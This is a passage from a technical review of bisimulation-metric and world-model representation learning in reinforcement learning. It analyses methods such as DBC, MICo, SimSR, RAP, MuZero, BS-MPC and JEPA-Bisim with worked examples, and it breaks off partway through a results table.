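$$J(\phi) = \Big(\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\| - |r_1-r_2| - \gamma\, D\big(\hat{P}(\cdot|\phi(x_1),a_1),\, \hat{P}(\cdot|\phi(x_2),a_2)\big)\Big)^2$$

This method resembles the iterative calculation of the exact metric, but it updates one pair at a time and uses current latent distances in place of the true distances between next states. Luo and colleagues prove that this substitution is harmless if the encoder is already an isometric embedding. During training it isn't, so each estimate is computed from other estimates.

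All five methods target the policy-specific bisimulation metric or a relative of it, because a maximum over actions is impractical when actions are continuous. However, the replay buffer also contains steps the agent took under older policies, so the estimates don't correspond to any single policy. Using single rewards instead of averages also causes error. Suppose that in each of two states the policy chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 0 and one with reward 1. The average rewards are equal, but two sampled rewards differ by 0.5 on average, so the training signal pushes the states' representations apart unnecessarily.

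### DBC: Gaussian predictions

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) introduced deep bisimulation for control (DBC) in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. They wanted an agent that drives a car, for example, to ignore clouds and the details of buildings. An encoder that has to reconstruct the whole image can't ignore them, because it has to reproduce them.

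DBC's transition model predicts a Gaussian distribution over next latent states. This makes it easy to calculate the 2-Wasserstein distance, a variant of the Wasserstein distance that averages the squares of the distances moved and then takes the root. For Gaussians with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and independent coordinates with standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, it is

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \|\sigma_1-\sigma_2\|^2}$$

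Squaring gives more weight to rare but long moves. In the earlier example, $x$ always leads to the goal $g$, while $y$ leads to $g$ with probability 0.8 and to the dead end $z$ with probability 0.2. If $g$ lies at 10 on a line and $z$ at 0, the next state after $y$ has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. The formula gives $\sqrt{2^2+4^2} \approx 4.47$, whereas the ordinary Wasserstein distance is 2. With a discount of 0.9, DBC's target for the distance between $x$ and $y$ is about 4.02 instead of 1.8.

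The Gaussian assumption can also make distances too small. Suppose one next state lies at 2 or 8 with equal probability, and another lies at 5 with probability 0.64 and at 0 or 10 with probability 0.18 each. Both have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so the formula gives a distance of zero between them, although the ordinary Wasserstein distance is 2.64.

DBC, as published, measures latent distance by adding up the absolute differences in each coordinate. The states $A$ to $D$ from earlier don't fit into any Euclidean space, but they do fit under this distance, with $A$ at the origin and the others one unit along separate axes. According to Luo and colleagues, however, DBC's code uses the Huber distance, which squares small differences and violates the triangle inequality, which every bisimulation metric satisfies. For example, the Huber distance between 0 and 1 on a line is 0.5,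 but the distances from 0 to the midpoint and from the midpoint to 1 are 0.125 each, or 0.25 in total.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, point out that even the published version does not meet the conditions of existing proofs that a unique bisimulation metric exists. That version replaces the Wasserstein distance with the 2-Wasserstein distance, measures distance differently inside and outside that term, and uses learned dynamics instead of the true ones. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove that their distances converge to the metric of an optimal policy, but they assume that the policy improves continuously. A bad encoder can prevent this improvement because the policy acts on the latent states.

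### MICo: states at a distance from themselves

Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, avoid the Wasserstein distance altogether. MICo stands for "matching under independent couplings", and the distance is the solution of

$$U(x,y) = |R^\pi(x)-R^\pi(y)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(x',y')\big]$$

where the average is over next states $x'$ and $y'$ that occur independently of each other. The Wasserstein distance pairs up the possible outcomes as cheaply as possible, while MICo pairs them at random. The agent can therefore learn the distance from sampled steps without a transition model.

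Castro and colleagues show that such learning converges by treating every pair of states as a single state of a larger environment, in which the reward is the difference between the two states' rewards. MICo is the value function of that environment, so standard methods for learning values apply. The convergence proof for sampled steps requires that rewards depend only on the state. The computation needed to calculate the distance exactly grows with the fourth power of the number of states, compared with the fifth power for the full bisimulation metric. MICo keeps the guarantee that the values of two states under the policy differ by no more than the distance between them.

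The price is that a state can be at a distance from itself. Suppose $x$ and $y$ pay the same reward, and $g$ and $z$ are 10 apart and lead only to themselves. Two independent runs from $y$ end in different places with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$, while runs from $x$ and $y$ do so with probability 0.2:

$$U(y,y) = 0.9 \times 0.32 \times 10 = 2.88, \qquad U(x,y) = 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 1.8$$

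So under MICo, $y$ is closer to $x$ than to itself. If the policy ignores wall colour, two versions of $y$ that differ only in wall colour are bisimilar, but the MICo distance between them is also 2.88. The distance combines how different two states are with how uncertain their futures are, so it can't be read as a measure of difference alone.

A Euclidean distance can't represent this, because every vector is at distance zero from itself. Castro and colleagues therefore use both the lengths of two latent vectors and the angle $\theta$ between them:

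$$U(x,y) \approx \frac{\|\phi(x)\|^2+\|\phi(y)\|^2}{2} + \beta\,\theta\big(\phi(x),\phi(y)\big)$$

The angle between two identical vectors is zero, so only the squared length remains. The length of a latent vector therefore encodes how far the state is from itself, and the angle encodes the rest of its distance to other states. Subtracting half of each state's self-distance from the distance between two states gives the reduced distance. For $x$ and $y$, it is $1.8 - 0 - 1.44 = 0.36$.

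The values of $x$ and $y$ differ by 1.8, so the reduced distance is no longer guaranteed to be at least as large as the difference in value. Castro and colleagues prove this with an example of their own. In random decision problems, they find that the reduced distance still exceeds the difference in value on average. It could still fall short for many individual pairs of states.

The angle also limits which distances the network can represent. An angle between two vectors is at most $\pi$, and most of the experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, so the angular part can't exceed about 0.31. That is slightly less than the 0.36 needed between $x$ and $y$, and far less than the 10 needed between $g$ and $z$. Both $g$ and $z$ should have length zero, since their futures are certain, and a vector of length zero has no direction. The network can only get closer to the correct distance between them by giving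 them self-distances that they shouldn't have.

A training signal can still be useful without producing accurate distances. Castro and colleagues found that adding the MICo loss improved the overall scores of all five agents they tested on 60 Atari games. They also tested the loss on robot control from images with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used model-free method for continuous actions, and SAC with MICo did best. Replacing DBC's metric loss with MICo's raised DBC to the level of plain SAC, which suggests that DBC's own metric loss had been hurting its performance.

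### SimSR and RAP

SimSR and RAP, both from 2022, modify MICo. According to Luo and colleagues, SimSR (by Zang, Li and Wang) scales every latent vector to length 1 and uses the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It samples the next latent states from a learned transition model. SimSR can't always match its target exactly, because the cosine distance is at most 2, while behavioural distances can reach 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.99. The cosine distance is also always zero between identical vectors, although independent sampling gives a target of 2.88 for two versions of $y$.

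RAP, by Chen and Pan, corrects the error that comes from using single rewards. For two independently sampled rewards,

$$|\mathbb{E}[r_1]-\mathbb{E}[r_2]| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1-r_2)^2\big]-\mathrm{Var}(r_1)-\mathrm{Var}(r_2)}$$

If both rewards are 0 or 1 with equal probability, this gives $\sqrt{0.5-0.25-0.25}=0$, as it should. A separate network estimates the variances. In theory, RAP also averages the possible next states before comparing them, so randomness does not add to the distance.

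The table shows how each of the five methods implements the recipe, according to Luo and colleagues' analysis of the methods' code. DBC-normed is a variant of DBC by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong that limits the length of latent vectors.

| Method | Distance between next latent states | Latent distance | Other losses besides the reinforcement learning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | 2-Wasserstein, Gaussian | Huber | Reward prediction, self-prediction |
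| DBC-normed | 2-Wasserstein, Gaussian | Huber, with limited vector length | Reward prediction, self-prediction |
| MICo | Independent samples from the buffer | Lengths and angle | None |
| SimSR | Independent samples from a model | Cosine | Self-prediction |
| RAP | 2-Wasserstein, Gaussian | Lengths and angle | Reward prediction, self-prediction |

Four of the five methods combine the metric loss with a self-prediction loss (last column), which trains the model to predict the next latent state from the current latent state and action. When one of these four does well, either loss could be responsible.

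### Exploding and collapsing latent spaces

The recipe can also fail because a learned transition model can make latent distances grow without limit. Suppose the model predicts next latent states that are always 20% farther apart than the current ones. With a discount of 0.9, even if all rewards are equal, each target is 1.08 times the current distance. If the encoder matches its targets for 50 rounds, the distances become almost 47 times as large. True dynamics can't cause this, because with rewards between 0 and 1 and this discount, no two states are more than 10 apart.

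Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed this explosion when they trained DBC to balance a pole with sparse rewards. To prevent it, they limit the length of every latent vector that the encoder produces or the model predicts. In the example the limit would be 5, the smallest that allows two states to be 10 apart. With this limit, training stayed stable and the agent reached the maximum return. However, the latent vectors sometimes all ended up near the maximum length, so there may be a better way to normalise them.

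The opposite failure is collapse, in which the recipe gives every observation the same latent state. This can happen when an agent hasn't found any reward yet, because all the rewards in its buffer are the same. Unlike in the museum without rewards, the full metric would still separate states that differ in their access to the reward, but the policy-specific metric is zero because the policy never reaches the reward. A policy acting on identical latent states can't respond differently to different situations, which makes the reward even harder to find.

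Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also derive how small the distances become when rewards are rare. Draw two states independently from those that the policy visits in the long run, and assume that transitions are deterministic. The pair of next states is then just as typical as the first pair, so the average distance $\bar{d}$ and the average reward difference $\bar{r}$ satisfy

$$\bar{d} = \bar{r} + \gamma\,\bar{d}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \bar{d} = \frac{\bar{r}}{1-\gamma}$$

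If the agent receives a reward of 1 on 1% of its steps, $\bar{r}$ is about 0.02. With a discount of 0.9, the average distance is 0.2, out of a maximum of 10. In the pole-balancing task, the ratio between the average distance and $\bar{r}$ settled at the value the theory predicts.

They propose two remedies for collapse. The first is an intrinsic reward for reaching situations that the agent's transition model predicts badly. The second is an inverse dynamics loss, which trains the representation so that the action can be predicted from the latent states before and after a step. This preserves information about what the agent can control, even if controlling it brings no reward.

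They tested the remedies on a version of the pole-balancing task in which the agent earned a reward only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. SAC solved the task, but failed once the researchers added irrelevant random numbers to the observations. Agents with both intrinsic reward and limited vector length still solved it. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, every method without intrinsic reward scored near zero. DBC with intrinsic reward alone was unstable and failed. Only agents that also had the length limit succeeded, and the inverse dynamics loss made them learn faster and more reliably.

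These remedies change what the latent distances mean. An intrinsic reward makes the distances depend partly on what the agent can't yet predict, so they shift as it learns. The inverse dynamics loss trains the encoder to keep information that the metric ignores. That information is useful to someone looking for a world model, but keeping it can make the latent distances match the bisimulation metric less closely.

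A shorter time horizon for the metric also worked surprisingly well. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong gave future distances a smaller weight than the agent's discount on future rewards. This makes the guarantee about values much weaker. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.99 and a weight of 0.9, their bound allows two states at distance zero to differ in value by up to 180. Values can't differ by more than 100 anyway, so the bound is uninformative in this case.

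### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try new actions. In 2023, Zang, Li and colleagues examined the difficulties of this setting in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-Based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Some of these difficulties follow directly from training representations to match a behavioural metric.

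Suppose the dataset contains only five visits to $y$. There is about a 33% chance that all five led to $g$. In that case, the recipe puts $x$ and $y$ at distance zero instead of 1.8, and no further experience can correct the mistake. An agent that was still exploring would keep returning to $y$ and eventually end up in $z$. The dataset may also contain steps into a state but none from it. The distances from that state then depend on how the encoder generalises, and the recipe passes any errors back to earlier states.

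The metric also reflects the policy that collected the data. That policy may be much worse than the one the agent is trying to learn, so the metric can miss differences between states that matter only under a better policy.

### Does the encoder ignore noise?

Until recently, researchers judged these methods mainly by the rewards the agents earned, often with natural videos playing in the background as a distraction. To test whether the metric loss was responsible for the results, Luo and colleagues compared DBC, DBC-normed, MICo, SimSR and RAP with two baselines, plain SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP adds reward prediction and self-prediction to SAC but has no metric loss.

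The study covers 370 task configurations from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks:

- 200 configurations give the agent the robot's physical state along with varying amounts of random noise.
- 30 more mix state and noise through a random matrix, so that every input number contains some of both.
- 84 use images, with a clean background, natural images or videos in colour or greyscale, or random noise in every pixel.
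- 56 use images with different backgrounds in training and testing.

In all these tasks, the noise evolves independently of the robot and never affects the reward. The researchers can therefore create bisimilar observations by combining the same robot state with different noise, without calculating the exact metric.

They use such pairs to define the denoising factor. Pos is the average latent distance between two observations with the same relevant state but different noise. Neg is the average latent distance between two observations drawn independently from the agent's experience. The denoising factor is

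$$\text{DF} = \frac{\text{Neg}-\text{Pos}}{\text{Neg}+\text{Pos}}$$

If changing the background moves the latent state by 0.5 on average, and two random observations are 2 apart, the factor is $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. It is 0 if changing the noise moves the latent state as far as switching to a random observation does, and 1 if changing the noise doesn't move it.

A denoising factor of 1 shows that the encoder is invariant to noise, but not that the distances between relevant states are correct. In the 3×3 grid, an encoder that ignores the wall colour and gives each combination of square and heading an arbitrary code would score 1. An encoder that records only whether the robot is in the centre would also score 1. The factor depends only on the ratio of two distances, so a latent space that has shrunk almost to a point can still score close to 1.

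The policy also influences the factor, because it determines which observations the agent collects. To make the comparison fair, Luo and colleagues use a SAC agent to collect the data for every method, and they train a second encoder on this data with only the metric loss. If the method needs a transition model, they train one on the encoder's latent states but don't let its errors change the encoder.

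### What the metric loss adds

When each method trained with all its losses, SimSR earned the most reward in most tasks based on physical states, and RAP in most tasks based on images. DBC consistently came last. The two baselines without a metric loss did well in both kinds of task. Luo and colleagues note that a similar baseline had already beaten DBC in a 2021 study by Tomar and colleagues.

We can learn little about metrics from RAP's success, however. Luo and colleagues followed RAP's published code in setting the weight $\beta$ on the angle to one millionth, which they note almost disables metric learning.

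SimSR's success has other explanations too. When the researchers removed the self-prediction loss from a basic version of SimSR, performance in noisy tasks dropped sharply. Normalisation was the other important ingredient. SimSR normalises its latent vectors by design, while the other methods did not do so in the tasks based on physical states, apart from DBC-normed with its length limit. Luo and colleagues therefore added layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers in each latent vector to a common mean and spread, followed by an adjustment that the network learns. Rewards in these tasks range from 0 to 1,000:

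| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP with layer normalisation | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 348 | 776 | 761 |
| Quadruped, running | 381 | 891 | 847 |
| Finger, turning (hard) | 168 | 926 | 885 |
| Hopper, hopping | 31 | 195 | 234 |

With layer normalisation, DeepMDP, which has no metric loss, did about as well as SimSR. Most of the other methods also improved, though not in every task. For example, SAC's reward for the running walker fell from 635 to 535.

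The experiment with separate encoders supports the same explanation. The metric loss alone filtered out some noise, but self-prediction alone filtered out more. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction helped only a little, and adding a metric loss generally didn't help. Layer normalisation improved the denoising factor greatly for encoders trained by self-prediction, but only slightly for those trained by a metric loss. MICo's denoising factor stayed relatively low, as one would expect from a distance that can be positive between a state and itself.

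Self-prediction probably filters out random noise because the model can't predict noise that changes at every step, so the encoder can reduce the prediction error by dropping the noise from the latent state. This doesn't explain how an encoder learns to ignore a video, whose next frame may be predictable. Self-prediction can help only weakly in that case, because the encoder can predict its own latent state equally well with or without the video.

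The policy-specific metrics behind these methods don't guarantee that noise disappears either. As with the red and blue rooms earlier, they can separate bisimilar states in which the policy acts differently. Luo and colleagues show that this can happen even with an optimal policy, if two actions are equally good. Suppose the agent can choose between the rewards of the earlier states $p$ and $q$, and its policy chooses based on the background colour. Then two observations that differ only in that colour are at distance 2.

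The distance between states that differ only in noise is guaranteed to be zero only if the policy ignores the noise. But the policy acts on the encoder's latent states, so if these still contain noise, the policy can depend on it. The distance can then be nonzero, which trains the encoder to keep the noise. Sampling actions randomly early in training may reduce this problem in practice, because it weakens the link between noise and action.

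The greyscale background videos used in most earlier studies were hardly more difficult for SAC and DeepMDP than a clean background. Even when the test videos were new, SAC lost little reward. Unfamiliar still images were much harder for all the methods, probably because training with a background that never changes does little to make the encoder separate it from the robot. The hardest image tasks were those with random noise in every pixel.

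The study covers only continuous robot control with SAC, whereas many of MICo's gains came from Atari games. Luo and colleagues mostly kept the settings the original papers had tuned for images, even in tasks without images, and they tested DBC-normed without the intrinsic reward and the inverse dynamics loss. More importantly for inspection, a denoising factor doesn't measure how closely the latent distances match the exact metric. The study therefore gives good evidence that the metric loss contributes little to filtering noise in these tasks, but it doesn't establish whether the loss arranges the relevant states more accurately than self-prediction does.

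### Revisions since 2025

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (July 2025) tried to repair the metric itself by reformulating it in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They start from two states in which the policy chooses with equal probability between an action with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1. One of the actions differs between the states, but the average reward is the same, and the policy-specific distance is zero. They object that an agent that merged the two states would have to follow the same policy in both.

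The proposed solution compares every action in one state with every action in the other and averages the absolute reward differences. This gives 0.5 for the two states, but comparing either state with itself also gives 0.5. The new term therefore doesn't distinguish the two states, and it brings back the effect that RAP was meant to remove.

More usefully, the proposal also defines distances between state-action pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that these distances bound the differences in $Q^\pi$, which the ordinary policy-specific metric doesn't do for actions the policy never takes. For example, a sideways step leads to $g$ from one of the two squares and to $z$ from the other. With a discount of 0.9, the distance between these two steps is 9, even if the policy always steps forward. Such distances retain information about what would happen if the agent acted differently, but the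 agent needs some experience of stepping sideways to learn them.

They also let the relative weight of rewards and next states change during training. Training adjusts the weight to reduce the gap between the network's latent distances and their target, so the target can move towards the latent distances as well as the other way round. Two agents trained like this may end up with different weights, and an inspector would then have to compare each agent's latent distances with a different metric. Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced the original distances in MICo and SimSR with their own and report better performance on robot control tasks. Because they measured performance by the rewards agents earned, the improvement doesn't show that the latent distances became more accurate.

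*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, from February 2026, returns to collapse. It replaces the actual rewards with samples from a learned Gaussian prediction, whose spread can't fall below a fixed minimum. Even if the agent has never found a reward, two sampled predictions will almost always differ, so the distances don't shrink to zero. The agent also receives a bonus for moving to latent states far from the average one. The paper reports better exploration than recent competing methods in robot manipulation and maze tasks with sparse rewards.

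The extra distance comes from randomness in the predictions, though, not from differences between states. If the predictor gives every state a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, two samples differ by 0.11 on average. With a discount of 0.9, the target distance is then about 1.13 for every pair of states, including two observations of the same situation. This prevents the latent states from merging, but their arrangement contains no information about the environment. The predictor does better once the agent has found some rewards, because it learns to predict the sum of rewards over several steps. Situations a few steps from a reward then get different predictions from those farther away, and the encoder can start to separate them.

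## Latent spaces of agents with an explicit world model

The transition models in the previous section only helped to train an encoder. An agent with an explicit world model also uses its predictions to choose actions or to train on imagined experience. The training target largely determines which facts about the environment the agent's latent states preserve.

### What each training target preserves

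Agents of the Dreamer family learn partly by reconstruction, in which a decoder has to recreate each image from the latent state. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) explains that in noisy environments this favours textures and backgrounds over small objects that matter for the task. A four-pixel warning light makes up about 0.1% of a 64×64 image, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. But reconstruction has the advantage that it doesn't depend on rewards. In the museum without rewards, a model must still tell the rooms apart to redraw the picture on each wall.

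MuZero and TD-MPC (temporal difference model predictive control) have no decoder. MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and its own policy, while TD-MPC learns to predict rewards, action values and its own next latent state. In the museum, a latent state that never changes would predict every reward and value perfectly. Elsewhere these agents can drop the wall colour, but their losses don't force them to. *Bisimulation Metric for Model Predictive Control* (Shimizu and Tomizuka, 2024) argues that TD-MPC's encoder struggles to filter out noise because no part of the loss addresses the encoder directly.

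Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) use a self-prediction loss, usually without rewards. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) describe how this loss favours what they call slow features, such as backgrounds and lighting. If an encoder records only a static background, its next latent state is trivial to predict because the background doesn't change between frames. They cite experiments by Sobal and colleagues (2022) that found this behaviour. For the same reason, self-prediction doesn't make an encoder drop a wall colour that stays the same throughout a run.

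Toso and colleagues add their own evidence by testing DINO-WM, a world model that works on features from DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a large collection of images. In PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a target in a maze, DINO-WM succeeded in 80% of attempts with the familiar background but only 48% with a strong colour gradient. DINO-WM leaves the image encoder unchanged during training, so the information about the background came with the pretrained features. The result therefore shows that the planner is sensitive to the background, but it does not show that learning to predict made the encoder give more weight to it.

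### Value equivalence

In 2020 Grimm and colleagues introduced value equivalence, the idea that a model only has to be right about what the agent will use it for. The definition relies on the Bellman update, which takes a function $v$ on the states and a policy $\pi$ and looks one step ahead:

$$(T^\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, v(s')\Big]$$

According to the summary in *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), a model is value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if its update gives the same result as the environment's for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. Order-$k$ value equivalence compares the results of $k$ updates in a row. In the limit as $k$ goes to infinity, called proper value equivalence, the choice of $v$ no longer matters, and the model only has to give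 the correct $V^\pi$ for every policy in $\Pi$.

How strict the definition is depends on the two sets. If $\Pi$ contains all policies and $\mathcal{V}$ all functions, only a completely correct model satisfies it, because setting $v$ to zero everywhere reveals the reward of each action, and setting it to 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere then reveals the probability of reaching that state.

With smaller sets, a model can be value equivalent and still wrong about the dynamics. Suppose a model treats the earlier state $q$, whose reward is delayed, like $p$, which has the same value but gives its reward immediately. There is only one policy, so the model is properly value equivalent. But it predicts the wrong reward and next state in $q$, and no bisimulation would merge the two states. One-step value equivalence rules out this model if $\mathcal{V}$ contains the zero function, because the update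 at $q$ then gives 0 in the environment and 1 in the model.

He and colleagues liken properly value-equivalent models to $Q^\Pi$-irrelevance abstractions, which preserve the action values of every policy in $\Pi$. They add that correctness for all deterministic policies is the loosest condition of this type that guarantees optimal planning.

MuZero is trained to predict rewards and policies as well as values. It encodes the first state of a real sequence of steps, rolls its model forward using the actions the agent took, and compares its three predictions at each step with their targets. The reward target is the real reward, the value target is an estimate from later rewards and search, and the policy target is how often the search tried each action. An encoder that merged $p$ and $q$ would therefore get at least one immediate reward wrong.

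In a deterministic environment, two states are bisimilar exactly when every sequence of actions yields the same rewards from both. A model that predicted the rewards correctly for all action sequences would therefore have to give different latent states to any two states that aren't bisimilar. But MuZero trains only on sequences that the agent has taken, so whether its latent states preserve these distinctions depends on how well the model generalises to other sequences.

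### MuZero's model under other policies

He and colleagues tested this by training 30 agents to balance a pole in Cart Pole, 30 to land a spacecraft in a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 to play Breakout. All three environments are deterministic and fully observable, the setting for which MuZero was designed. For a state $s_t$ and a sequence of $h$ actions, the model's error is

$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_t^k\Big|$$

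where $r_{t+k}$ is the real reward and $u_t^k$ the reward that the model predicts after $k$ imagined steps. For a policy, they average the signed differences over the action sequences it would produce in the real environment and then take the absolute value.

They found that the model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and that its accuracy fell as the policy moved further from the one that collected the data. This limits how much the agent can improve its behaviour by planning. The measure is also lenient because errors can cancel. If a model predicts a reward of 1 one step too late and the discount is 0.9, the error in value is only 0.1, whereas the discounted absolute errors at each step add up to 1.9.

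MuZero nevertheless performed substantially better when it planned than when it sampled actions directly from its policy network. He et al. note that the search uses the value network to evaluate the states where it stops looking ahead, so the model may not account for all of the improvement. The search also favours actions that the policy network rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those actions. He et al. speculate that the model serves mainly as a more powerful way to represent values and policies.

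An inspector who tested MuZero's model only on the agent's own games would overestimate how much the model covers. Comparing the model with the policy-specific bisimulation metric has the same weakness, because that metric ignores actions the agent avoids.

### Adding a bisimulation loss

Several groups have added a bisimulation loss to explicit world models, mainly to make them ignore distractions. Sun and colleagues started from DreamerV3 and removed the image decoder. Their model has two branches that share a memory of earlier steps. One branch receives video with half of it hidden by random blocks, each 10×10 pixels and four frames long. The other receives the full video, and its weights are a slowly moving average of the first branch's weights. One loss makes the latent states of the two branches agree. Another trains a behavioural metric in the usual way, using cosine distances and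 next latent states sampled from the model.

The experiments covered six robot control tasks with plain backgrounds, the same six with videos behind the robot, and two manipulation tasks with realistic images of homes in the background. When the robot had to turn on a tap, the model's average score after 100,000 training steps was 278, compared with 138 for DreamerV3. When it had to lift a cube, the score was 284, hardly better than the 274 of TIA, an earlier method that models distractions separately. On a pole swing-up task, the model did slightly worse than DeepMDP, possibly because the random masking sometimes hid the thin pole. Removing either the masking or the bisimulation loss reduced performance. These results measure task performance, not how closely the latent distances match a bisimulation metric.

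Sun and colleagues argue that the masking is necessary because a bisimulation loss can leave noise in the latent state when the transition model is only approximate. Their numerical example doesn't establish this. They compare two latent states, each with three relevant coordinates and two noise coordinates, and find that the pair satisfies the bisimulation equation to within 0.001. But they used cosine similarity, whereas the loss uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. With the distance, the error is about 0.059, above their tolerance of 0.01. Both states also have the same noise values, so the pair can't show whether the loss would remove noise that differs between states.

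Shimizu and Tomizuka added a bisimulation loss to TD-MPC and called the result BS-MPC. For two latent states $z$ and $z'$ with rewards $r$ and $r'$ and predicted next latent states $\hat{z}_+$ and $\hat{z}'_+$, the loss is

$$\Big(\|z - z'\|_1 - |r - r'| - \gamma\,\|\hat{z}_+ - \hat{z}'_+\|_2^2\Big)^2$$

They derive it from DBC's loss by assuming that the model predicts a single next state with certainty. The 2-Wasserstein distance is then the distance between the two predicted points, but the published formula squares it. Next states 0.1 apart therefore count as 0.01 apart, and next states 10 apart count as 100 apart. An encoder that minimised this loss exactly would not reproduce bisimulation distances.

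BS-MPC still did well compared with TD-MPC. In 26 control tasks with the robot's physical state as input, TD-MPC often collapsed after about a million steps, while BS-MPC kept improving, most clearly with simulated dogs and humanoids. In ten image tasks, the two were about equal. BS-MPC did better in all five tasks with driving videos playing in the background.

The bisimulation loss may not explain all of this. TD-MPC encodes only the first observation of a training sequence and predicts the rest from its own predictions, whereas BS-MPC encodes every observation. Encoding every observation shortens training and could also make it more stable. Shimizu and Tomizuka also chose the weight of the bisimulation loss separately for different environments. They prove that an encoder nearly preserves the total reward along a trajectory if its latent distances are close to the bisimulation metric,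 but their main comparisons are of returns and training time, which don't show whether the encoder meets this condition.

### Bisimulation without rewards

Toso and colleagues keep DINOv2's features fixed and train a second, smaller encoder on them, along with a transition model. Their bisimulation loss leaves out the reward and makes the distance between two latent states match the discounted distance between their predicted next states. They argue that leaving out the reward suits a model that must plan for new goals, because rewards would tie it to one task.

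Without rewards, however, all bisimulation distances are zero, as in the museum, so the loss by itself pushes all latent states together. A regulariser that requires a minimum variance in the latent states and the self-prediction loss have to prevent this. But a constant latent state would also satisfy the self-prediction loss, so the resulting arrangement of latent states must depend heavily on the regulariser.

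The standard version of this regulariser requires variance in every direction. Toso and colleagues noticed that DINOv2's features vary most along a direction that mainly reflects the background, so after an initial phase they exempt the leading direction from this requirement. They tested the model on PointMaze and on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. On PushT, both models learned from only 1,000 samples. The last column gives the average relative change in success across four altered backgrounds and a test with moving dots.

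| Task | Model | Success with the familiar background | Change under altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 80% | −21.5% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM, trained partly on random backgrounds | 82% | −7.8% |
| PointMaze | JEPA-Bisim | 78% | +3.1% |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 48% | −47.6% |
| PushT | JEPA-Bisim | 36% | −7.8% |

Each condition had 50 pairs of start and goal, so one success changes a rate by two percentage points. In PushT, the new model's success rate was lower under the original conditions but higher under altered ones, averaging about 33% against 25%. It also used 32 numbers for each image patch instead of 384.

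The altered backgrounds appeared only in testing, so during training the bisimulation loss never compared two versions of the same situation with different backgrounds. The robustness must come from something less direct, such as the smaller latent space or the exemption for the direction that reflects the background. Unlike the other two studies, this one plots the latent space, showing three states against three backgrounds each. After 50 rounds of training with the standard regulariser, the versions of each state were still separated by background. After 40 more rounds with the modified regulariser, they clustered better. The plot is some evidence about which states the encoder groups together, but Toso and colleagues don't calculate a correlation with a bisimulation metric.

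### Regularising the dynamics

A designer can also shape the latent space by making the transitions simpler. Saanum, Dayan and Schulz, in *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models*, use a model that predicts the change $\Delta$ that an action causes, so that the next latent state is $z + \Delta$. Their parsimonious latent space model (PLSM) limits how much $\Delta$ can depend on $z$. A small network first extracts a code $h$ from the latent state and the action, and the model then predicts $\Delta$ from $h$ and the action alone. The loss adds a penalty on the size of $h$ to the prediction error:

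$$\|\phi(s_{t+1}) - (z_t + \Delta)\|^2 + \beta\,\|h\|^2$$

If $h$ were always zero, each action would shift every latent state by the same amount. Taking the same action in two latent states would then preserve the distance between them, so the transitions would be Lipschitz with a constant of 1. Real environments contain walls and other exceptions, so the penalty only discourages dependence on the state.

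Saanum and colleagues added PLSM to TD-MPC, which clearly improved performance in four of five control tasks. When they added it to a model-free agent with a self-prediction loss, the average score on 26 Atari games rose from 61.5% to 67.1% of the human level. PLSM also predicted latent states several steps ahead more accurately in five of six datasets. When the images of moving shapes were very noisy, almost 60% of its predictions were still correct after ten steps, compared with less than 50% without the penalty.

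Using probes, they could also read the positions, sizes and orientations of the shapes from $z$ with high accuracy, but much less accurately from $h$. When an action moved only one shape, $h$ contained more information about that shape than about the average one. In a small grid with a wall in the middle, the latent positions formed a more regular layout than those of the unregularised model, which were warped. This is direct evidence about latent geometry, but they didn't compare the layout with a bisimulation metric.

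The penalty can make a model leave out things that the agent doesn't control. PLSM did not help in Pong, where the opponent moves its own paddle. Applying the penalty to only half of the latent state gave the best predictions in the two Atari datasets. If the penalty applies to the whole latent state, an inspector might find little information about the opponent there, even though the opponent affects the reward.

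In *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space*, Delliaux, François-Lavet and colleagues (2025) build known symmetries into the latent space. An agent that keeps turning eventually faces its original direction, so they represent its heading as a position on a circle, and each turn adds an angle. They represent its position on the floor with ordinary coordinates. A further loss keeps each action from changing coordinates it shouldn't affect, such as the position during a turn.

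They measured how often the true next latent state was the closest candidate to the model's prediction, using transitions that the model hadn't seen in training:

| Environment | With the circle | Without it, same number of latent dimensions |
|---|---|---|
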